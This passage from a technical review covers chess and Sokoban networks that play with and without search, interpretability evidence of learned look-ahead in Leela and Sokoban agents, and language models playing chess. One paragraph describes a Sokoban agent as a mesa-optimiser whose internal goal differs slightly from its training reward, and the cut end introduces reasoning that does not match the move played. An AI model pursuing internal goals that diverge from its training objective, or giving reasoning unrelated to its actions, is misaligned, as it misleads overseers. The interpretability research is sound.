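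Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups form nearly separate pools, and ratings from separate pools can't be compared directly. Second, people often resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games. If several moves win, it gives each a win probability of nearly 100%, so it may start one winning plan and switch to another on the next move. Third, a chess master who looked at its games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do. The researchers didn't measure how much each explanation contributed.

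They partly fixed the second problem by using Stockfish. When the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish preferred. The rated program therefore relied on explicit search to finish some of the games it was already winning.

### Was it grandmaster level?

Ruoss and colleagues called a rating of 2895 grandmaster level, though they limited the claim to games against people. Players earn the grandmaster title in slow over-the-board games, where they need a rating of 2500. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" for such networks. They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. Slow games would be a harder test, because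 the extra time would help only the human players.

The Leela team responded in February 2024 with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network*, which reports a test on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. Leela's newest networks solved more of the puzzles than DeepMind's network when both scored every legal move. The newest, BT4, did better than DeepMind's network even when BT4 used only its policy, which takes a single pass through the network.

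Puzzle results don't necessarily carry over to games, but later matches supported the Leela team. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) played 1,000 games between their own 240-million-weight network and DeepMind's. With DeepMind's network fixed at 2299, theirs was rated 2347 using its policy and 2385 using its value output. The policy player also needed about one thirty-third as much computation per move. DeepMind's network was therefore not the strongest searchless player for long, if it ever was. But Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a standard network could approximate Stockfish's search, which these comparisons don't test.

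### What search adds in chess

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. AlphaZero and Leela each entered in three versions. The first played the policy's top move. The second used the value output to score the position after every legal move, so it looked one ply ahead, as the original TD-Gammon had. The third ran MCTS with 400 simulations a move.

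| Engine | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations | Gain over policy | Gain over value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | 693 | 478 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | 566 | 440 |

Leela's value player would be expected to score about 7% against the version with 400 simulations. The value player evaluates about 30 positions a move, so the search used about 13 times as many evaluations to gain 440 rating points, or roughly 118 points per doubling. A search of 400 simulations is tiny by tournament standards.

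Search added less to Leela's policy than to AlphaZero's. Without search, Leela's policy was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, but with search Leela's lead was only 388. This would make sense if a better network already picks some of the moves that a search would find. The evidence is weaker for the value players, where search added only 38 points less for Leela than for AlphaZero, about the margin of error. Leela's developers have also changed its search, so the network may not account for the whole difference.

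DeepMind's network was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data was rated 2711. This gap implies an expected score of about 8.5% for the network against that version of Stockfish.

Stockfish's rating rose from 2711 to 2935 when it spent 1.5 seconds on the whole position instead of 50 milliseconds on each legal move, although the total time was about the same. In a normal search Stockfish can spend most of its time on promising moves, whereas the labelling method gave hopeless moves the same time as the rest. DeepMind's network was rated 636 points below Stockfish with normal search, which gives the network an expected score of about 2.5% against it.

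### Leela's transformers

Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* explains why the project abandoned the convolutional design it had inherited from AlphaZero. In that design, information about a piece in one corner needed at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner, although a bishop can cover the same distance in one move. A transformer can link the two squares directly.

Leela's developers added a component called smolgen, which compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers and uses the list to strengthen or weaken the link between each pair of squares. For example, it can weaken the links along a diagonal that is blocked by locked pawns. The developers estimate that smolgen made the network play as if it were 50% larger, while slowing it by only 10%.

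The table gives the strength of each network's policy without search, compared with T78, the best convolutional network.

| Network | Date | Weights (millions) | Rating gain over T78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 | – |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 270 |

BT4 was about the same size as T78 and needed about 40% less computation per position. Its advantage therefore came from its design and training, and did not require slower search.

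*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) describes this design more fully and reports tests with and without search. The 191-million-weight network had a rating of 2374 using its policy and 2466 using its value output, on a scale that again put DeepMind's network at 2299. A convolutional Leela network of similar size had ratings of 2096 and 2168.

They then put the same two networks into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits:

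| Approximate simulations per game | Transformer's wins, draws, losses | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 846, 931, 223 | 112 |
| 320,000 | 806, 1,008, 186 | 111 |
| 640,000 | 779, 1,031, 190 | 105 |

Without search, the transformer's policy was 278 points stronger than the convolutional network's, but its lead in the full engine was only about 110. Search seems to have made up for much of the convolutional network's weakness, although the many draws would also have narrowed the gap. Four times as much search barely reduced the lead further, so a better network still helps an engine that searches a lot. Leela beat Stockfish with transformers in the final of TCEC's eleventh Cup, but Stockfish kept winning the much longer superfinals.

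### The teacher and the student

Chessformer learned from games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned to predict how often the search visited each move and how the game ended. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that networks trained on games by convolutional networks reached almost the same strength as networks trained on games by transformers. They concluded that the strength of the teacher, meaning the network and its search together, matters far more than the kind of network it uses.

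This is plausible, because the student learns only from the search's results. If two teachers choose equally good moves, it makes little difference how they found them. But Monroe and colleagues describe these experiments in one sentence and give no ratings, so the finding is less well supported than their match results.

A network trained to copy a search may not learn the best way to play without one. For example, a program that searches can safely play a sacrifice that wins only if five difficult moves follow, but a searchless network might miss one of them and would do better with a quieter move. The network also makes mistakes that the search would have avoided, so it reaches different positions, and its training games contain few examples of how to recover from those mistakes.

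Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct this in August 2026. They took BT4, which appears to be the same network that Monroe and colleagues had rated at 2374, and trained it further by self-play with no search at all. After each move, the program compared the network's estimates before and after. If *v* is the expected score of the player to move, the advantage of a move from position *s* to position *s′* is

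A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s).

The first term is 1 − v(s′) because the opponent is to move in the new position. If a player expected 0.50 before moving and the opponent expects 0.40 afterwards, A is 0.10, and training makes that move more likely.

The danger is that the network settles on one move too early and never tries the others again. The usual remedy is to reward it for spreading its probability over all the legal moves, but most of those are bad. Miłosz and colleagues instead penalised the new policy π for abandoning moves that the original policy π_base had considered promising:

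penalty = Σ π_base(a) ln(π_base(a) / π(a)).

They call this "prior-directed exploration". Suppose the original network gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new one gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The penalty is 1.28, and it would grow without limit as the last two probabilities approached zero. If the two policies swapped places in the formula, as in the kind of penalty DeepNash used, the penalty would be 0.60 and would rise only to 0.69 if the new network always played the first move.

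Without either penalty, the network ended up putting 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of opening moves. With the new penalty and 2,000 training steps, the best version gained 16.6 rating points over BT4 (±8.3). In a direct match of 1,000 games, it scored 52% (361 wins, 318 draws and 321 losses), which is less than two standard errors above even. Miłosz and colleagues had also picked this version from many, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The reversed penalty did about as well, gaining 16.2 points and scoring 54.5% against BT4.

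The network had therefore improved slightly on what it learned by imitation, but it was still much weaker than a program that searches. Adding the gain to BT4's rating gives about 2391. Leela with 400 simulations was rated 2858 in DeepMind's tournament, even though it used an older network and fewer simulations than the 600 used for BT4's training games. The two ratings come from different tournaments with the same reference player, so the 467-point gap is approximate.

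Most of the improvement came in positions where BT4 had nearly chosen the right move. In 71% of the puzzle positions that BT4 got wrong, the right move was its second choice. The new network corrected about 41% of the errors where BT4 had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where BT4 had given it less than 5%. A search can find such an unlikely move if it looks far enough, but a network learning from self-play without search has to try the move by chance before it can learn that it works.

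For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of BT4 directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores can therefore be very misleading about playing strength, so the Leela team's first reply to DeepMind would have been weak evidence without the later matches that supported it.

### Where the network alone falls short

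Forced checkmates show the limits of a single pass. Miłosz and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if BT4's top-ranked move kept the forced mate at every turn.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved by BT4's policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The extra training raised the figure for mate in four to about 81%. Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, which explains part of the decline. If its success on each move were independent of the others, it would need to find the right move about 90% of the time to solve 58% of five-move mates.

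Unfamiliar positions are another weakness. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-weight network to copy Stockfish's chosen moves, then tested it on Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The network still chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. It was rated 214 points above a deliberately weakened version of Stockfish in normal chess, but 24 points below that version in Chess960, where it had to rely on what it had learned from normal games while Stockfish could still work out the consequences of moves.

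This network was much weaker than DeepMind's or Leela's, so stronger networks might adapt better. Search doesn't guarantee good play in new situations either. Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on mazes unlike those in its training and found that planning helped with small changes but wasn't enough for large ones. MuZero had to search with a model it had learned from the old mazes, while Stockfish always has the exact rules.

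A network can also evaluate some positions more accurately than a very large search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, with a much weaker position, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break. Their largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, but the game was drawn. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

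### Search moved into training

The strongest chess networks that play without search depended on enormous amounts of it in training. Stockfish searched for about 765 million seconds to label DeepMind's training data. In that time, it could have played about 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each, enough for one side of nearly 13 million games at 40 moves a side. DeepMind's network would have to play more than that before its method used less search in total than Stockfish would, even if running the network took no computation.

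Leela's networks needed even more examples. Monroe and Chalmers trained theirs on 500 million games of about 200 positions each. At one search per position and 600 positions per search, producing those games took about 60 trillion evaluations.

A system that plays without search doesn't always need search in training to play well. AlphaStar reached a high level in StarCraft II, and DeepNash in Stratego, with no explicit search in training or play. In chess, though, the best searchless networks all began by copying programs that search, and Miłosz and colleagues' self-play training added little to what BT4 had learned by copying.

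Training can't store the result of every search, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before. The network has to learn patterns that improve its choices across many positions, while a search only has to improve the choice in the position on the board. Jones pointed to the same difference in Hex. This difference would explain why a network can learn so much of what search finds and still gain hundreds of points from a search of only 400 positions.

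## 2019 to 2026: planning found inside networks that do not search

A network that plays without explicit search might choose moves by recognising patterns in the current position, or by computing some of the moves that could follow. Match results can't distinguish the two, because both can produce good moves. Since 2019, researchers have looked for evidence inside the networks, first in the puzzle game Sokoban and then in chess.

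A network that plans in the full sense would do three things:

- It would represent moves that might come later.
- It would use those representations to choose its current move.
- It would compare alternatives by their consequences.

A network that represents future moves and uses them has learned look-ahead, even if it follows only one line of play. If it also compares several lines, it is doing something closer to search.

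### An agent that improves with time to think

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a maze until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on levels with four boxes. They gave it no rules, no model of the game and no search, so it learned only from rewards. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It also keeps its internal state between moves, so it can continue earlier computation.

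The network solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 96% for a large conventional network and 84% for an agent with a built-in component for simulating future moves. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the network's success rate fell by only 3.5%.

The agent then had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board didn't change during those steps, but the network kept running, and the agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the extra time.

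Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. An agent that plans should handle new situations, learn from little data and benefit from time to compute. But a network might do all this with a complicated set of learned habits, so other researchers looked inside the network.

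### Reading and changing the agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar agent and used probes to read its plans. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen.

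Each layer of the agent stores 32 numbers for every square. If **g** is this list of numbers, the probe gives each possible answer *k* the score

l_k = **w**_k · **g**,

and picks the answer with the highest score. With five answers, the probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that received the board instead of the agent's activations did much worse, which suggests that the agent had already worked out where it would go.

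When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several often grew at once. In some levels the agent first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent stood still for five steps, the decoded plans came to match its later moves more closely.

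However, a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. To test whether the agent used its plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

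| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe weights | Agent's own route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random weights, but the probe's weights clearly worked better on average. The plans also appeared at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time. Both findings suggest that the agent used the plans to choose its moves.

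Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on much harder levels. Their probe predicted the direction of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. When they tried to redirect a box, they succeeded 49% of the time. Many failures were attempts to push a box where it would obviously get stuck. When they tried all three other directions and counted success in any of them, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

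They also found that the agent often walked in a loop before making a push it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. Looping reduces the agent's reward but gives the network more time to compute, so training had apparently taught the agent to take the extra thinking time that Guez and colleagues had forced on it.

### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, each storing one number per square. In 59 of them, the "path channels", a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. Researchers can read these channels without a probe.

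Suppose a box must move six squares right to reach a target. The channel for pushing boxes right first becomes active near the box and near the target. The network's weights then extend this activity along the row, rightward from the box and leftward from the target, until the two parts meet. Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

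Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it, erasing the end of a blocked route so that another can form. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger activity survives. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression.

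Two further experiments support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the rate by 10.5%. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, where memorised solutions to small levels wouldn't have helped, although it had trained only on ten-by-ten boards. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately.

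Whether this counts as search depends on how the agent compares alternatives. The 2024 paper defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this, partly because probes found no value attached to each plan. The later paper shows that the agent can hold two routes at once and choose between them. The choice mostly depends on which route connects to the target first. Shorter routes usually connect sooner, so the agent tends to pick the shorter route without the extra computation of measuring length.

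It is only a substitute, though, because the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step and the path channels don't record how long a route is. Taufeeque and colleagues used this difference to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and say its internal measure of success differs slightly from the training reward.

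### Learned look-ahead in Leela

Chess is a harder case because an opponent replies to every move and Leela's network processes each position in a single pass through its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million weights, without Leela's usual tree search.

The researchers used puzzles in which one side has a single winning move. In one example, White's first move puts a knight on g6, Black replies by taking it with a pawn, and White's follow-up is checkmate with the rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the follow-up before it plays the first move.

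Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and removed those in which a much smaller network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave each of the winning side's moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. This left about 22,500 puzzles that were hard to solve at a glance but had a predictable continuation.

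Leela's transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. To find out which squares mattered, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the winning move.
2. They ran it on an altered board, with one piece moved or one pawn added or removed, where that move no longer worked.
3. They ran the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the activations of one square with those from the altered board.

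If the probability of the winning move drops sharply in step 3, the network needed the information on that square. The researchers chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the small network. This made it less likely that they were measuring a response to something obvious, such as an undefended queen.

In layer 10, replacing the activations on the follow-up's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers then set aside the altered square and the destinations of the first move and the follow-up, and replaced the activations on the most important remaining square in each puzzle. This lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

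They then traced how this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads, and each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much each square receives from every other. In head L12H12, in layer 12, the weight from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination was often the largest. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting all the other 4,095 to zero at once usually had a much smaller effect.

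Other heads seem to compute what the follow-up would achieve. Leela has 78 heads whose weights resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the follow-up was a rook move, for instance, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's destination square. In 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads that matched the follow-up's piece lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

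Finally, they trained a probe to read the follow-up from the network's activations. It predicted the destination square of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

The probe could be this accurate only because each puzzle had one clear line that Leela had found. Jenner and colleagues studied only that line and did not test whether Leela compared it with others.

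### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the winning side's third and fourth moves, the fifth and seventh half-moves of the line. Probes found information about both. Accuracy for the seventh half-move was low, though still higher than for a random network, and that move seems to be near the limit of how far this network looks ahead.

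L12H12 also carried information back from these later moves. It was most active when the opponent captured a piece that had just moved and the next move was to a different square. This held whether the capture came at the start of the line or later, so the network seems to have learned a mechanism that works at several depths. But the effects differed greatly between types of puzzle, and another head, L12H17, was more important in lines that didn't end in checkmate.

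Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves, A and B, a probability of about one half each. If the network compares the lines, corrupting its information about B's follow-up should make it more likely to play A. This often happened, and the same was true with A and B swapped. This is the most direct evidence that Leela compares the later consequences of alternative moves, although it comes from a small set of positions chosen to have two good moves.

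In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied alternative moves across the whole of BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated each part of the network with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a square that my knight can reach". To trace a move, they switched off features one by one, kept those that most affected the move's probability, and linked the ones that affected each other.

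They compared these pathways for the network's top two moves, keeping the 100 most influential features for each. The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of different features in the two sets:

| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Network strongly favours one move | 1.63% |
| Network is undecided | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
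| Random features, for comparison | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7.05% means the two sets share about 13 of their 100 features. The pathways also had little effect on each other. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, switching off a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

Leela therefore evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. That alone doesn't show that it looks ahead along each one, because a network that scored every move by its immediate appearance could also have separate pathways. Leela's output design also encourages separate pathways, since it calculates each move's final score from the squares where the move starts and ends.

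In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, this process misses a checkmate in one. White could mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the mating move's probability to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detected this pawn raised it to 90.6%. The researchers think the network gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving the pawn.

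### When the right move disappears

A similar failure turns out to be common in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a paper they revised in November 2026, read out the move that the network would choose after each layer. To do this, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the network's normal output. They also rated these partial networks in a tournament:

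| Last layer used (numbered from 0) | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The rating barely changes between layers 5 and 11, then rises steeply from layer 12, where head L12H12 carries information about the follow-up move back to the first move's square. Other heads in these layers also affect the choice of move, so look-ahead may not explain the whole rise.

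The same read-outs showed that the network often ranked the winning move first in an earlier layer but played a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgetting is not rare. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

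In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranked first just before the last component of the final layer.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe moves. To measure it, they used old handwritten evaluation terms from Stockfish, such as king safety. If π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move *m* after layer ℓ, and the move changes a term's score from c(s) to c(s′), the layer's preference is

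Σ_m π_ℓ(m) [c(s′) − c(s)].

Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and a sacrifice worsens it by 30. If one layer assigns them probabilities of 40% and 60%, the preference for king safety is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 = −10. If the next layer assigns them 80% and 20%, the preference rises to +10. Leela's late layers shifted in this direction, towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

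The researchers then changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. With this one change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed, but got 129 wrong that it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that the preference for safety contributes to forgetting, but the change probably does more than uncover solutions the network had already found. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the ordinary set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than normal games do, so a network that sacrifices more readily will solve more of them without necessarily playing better.

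Search usually corrected the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to generate training games, it visited the correct move most often in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles, and that move received 93.1% of visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the right answer. The network probably learned its preference for safe moves from ordinary games, where it is useful, and also applies it where it doesn't fit.

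The full engine also found the forgotten moves if it searched long enough. But it needed more search when the move probabilities came from the final layer than when they came from the layer before it, because MCTS tries low-probability moves less often. On puzzles that the network already solved, the final layer made the search more efficient.

### Is it only pattern recognition?

These measurements leave room for doubt that Leela looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela had solved and that had one predictable line. A network that had learned thousands of tactical patterns might recognise that a rook can often give mate on h4 after an exchange on g6. It would then need information from h4, and a probe could find the "future" move there even though the network had only matched the current position to a familiar type.

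The forgotten puzzles answer part of this objection, because they provide evidence of look-ahead even though Leela gets them wrong. Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found similar results. The probe predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, the weight in L12H12 that links the follow-up to the first move had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 weights combined.

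The forgotten puzzles are still a selected group. Each has a single winning line, the correct first move ranked first in at least one layer, and the network could find the later moves once it reached them. The results therefore don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Even among Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't capture the piece that had just moved. Such captures occurred in 83% of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47% before filtering.

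The results from Sokoban don't depend on this kind of selection. Bush and colleagues tested their probes on 1,000 levels without removing those the agent failed, and the later work explains how the weights build a route. But a Sokoban agent has no opponent and can continue the same plan over many moves, so these results can't show what happens in Leela.

Cruz acknowledges that his tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two may overlap, because a network could use learned patterns to work out what a future move would achieve. The experiments do rule out the possibility that Leela considers only the current position. Changing what it represents about a later move changes the move it plays now, which is enough to count as learned look-ahead.

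The evidence that Leela does anything like a minimax search is much weaker. Minimax depends on the opponent's best reply, but patching the reply's own square had little direct effect in either chess study, even though Cruz's probes found information about it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

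Leela's look-ahead is also short. The network does the same amount of computation for every position, however difficult, whereas the Sokoban agent can run its layers more times by walking in a loop. To look further, the engine has to use explicit search.

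## 2023 to 2026: language models and whether capable agents will plan explicitly

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model built to write English text, and users soon found that it could also play chess. Carlini, a computer scientist who plays casually, reported that it could beat him, while the more capable GPT-4 couldn't finish a game without making illegal moves. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) tested the model against chess engines in hundreds of games and put its rating at about 1750. It made illegal moves in 16% of the games, or about one illegal move in 230 if a game lasts 40 moves a side.

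GPT-3.5 played on learned intuition, continuing the text of the game with another move without writing any reasoning. DeepMind's searchless chess network was far stronger, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was limited by how little of its training concerned chess.

Later chat models mostly played chess worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. In his blog entry *21st November 2024*, Willison (2024) describes tests by the blogger Dynomight, who suspected that presenting the game as a conversation hurt the models' play. After much work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. One of the two most helpful changes was adding three examples of inputs and valid moves. When a model plays poorly without written reasoning, the cause may therefore be the prompt, even if the network has learned the skill.

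### Reasoning models in the Game Arena

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle opened the Game Arena, where general-purpose language models play each other. The first event was a chess knockout for eight models. Each match had up to four games, and a model won by reaching 2.5 points, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* on Chess.com reports that the organisers seeded the models using preliminary test matches.

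OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won the tournament. This is weak evidence that it was the best player, because a model with a 70% chance of winning each match would win all three rounds only 34% of the time. Chessdom reports that the organisers also ran more than 40 matches per pairing, with text input and no tools, for a rating list.

The rankings had changed by 2 February 2026, when Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two chess ratings, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, contrasted Stockfish's calculation with the models' "intuition" and noted that piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety appear in the models' written thoughts.

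These standings don't show how much the written thoughts helped. Gemini 3 differs from Gemini 2.5 in both its network and how it reasons, so its gain could come from either. A clearer test would give the same network different amounts of search.

### Two ways to add search to a language model

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) ran such a test at Google DeepMind. They trained MAV, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, entirely on text about board games. MAV reads a position and writes the legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning. It can also write the board that follows a move and recognise when a game has ended. Stockfish supplied the scores for MAV's chess training.

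In the first design, which Schultz and colleagues call external search, an ordinary program runs MCTS and stores the tree, using MAV where AlphaZero used its network. MAV's scores for the moves guide the search, and the best score becomes the value of the position. In chess, MAV also predicts the board after each move, so the program, like MuZero, searches without a separate copy of the rules. If MAV's output breaks the required format, the program stops exploring that position.

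In the second design, internal search, MAV writes out the search tree as text in a single answer. For the small tree at the start of this account, it would write move A, the replies worth 3 and 5, and the resulting value of 3. It would then do the same for B, get 1, and choose A. Schultz and colleagues trained MAV to do this on example minimax trees whose positions Stockfish had scored.

The table gives the chess results for external search. The league ratings come from games between the entrants, and the converted ratings are the same ratings on the scale of the CCRL blitz list.

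| Player | League rating | Converted rating |
|---|---|---|
| MAV alone | 1367 | 2923 |
| MAV with 100 simulations | 1435 | 2988 |
| MAV with 250 simulations | 1542 | 3088 |
| MAV with 500 simulations | 1592 | 3131 |
| MAV with 1,000 simulations | 1633 | 3157 |
| MAV with 2,000 simulations | 1707 | 3209 |
| Stockfish, top level, 2 seconds a move | 1990 | 3474 |

Search with 2,000 simulations added 340 points to MAV's league rating, or 286 on the converted scale. The converted ratings are rough because MAV with search is too slow to play blitz. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 63 league points. Search also helped in Chess960, Connect Four and Hex.

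Internal search made MAV stronger too, and its rating rose as it wrote larger trees. In one position MAV first preferred a move to d6, but after writing out its top three moves and their consequences it found a capture on g6, the only winning move. MAV produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, but the trees were small. The largest that Schultz and colleagues tested had four moves at each position and went two moves deep, so it held at most 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 positions. They left trees with five moves at each position and three levels, which would hold 156 positions, out of the training data because they didn't fit in the model's context.

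### When the written reasoning doesn't produce the move

MAV was trained to write a search that led to its answer, but other models may write reasoning that has little to do with the move they play. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) studied this in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, using a general language model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained copies of it on different kinds of chess data, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to chess questions but didn't check the reasoning.

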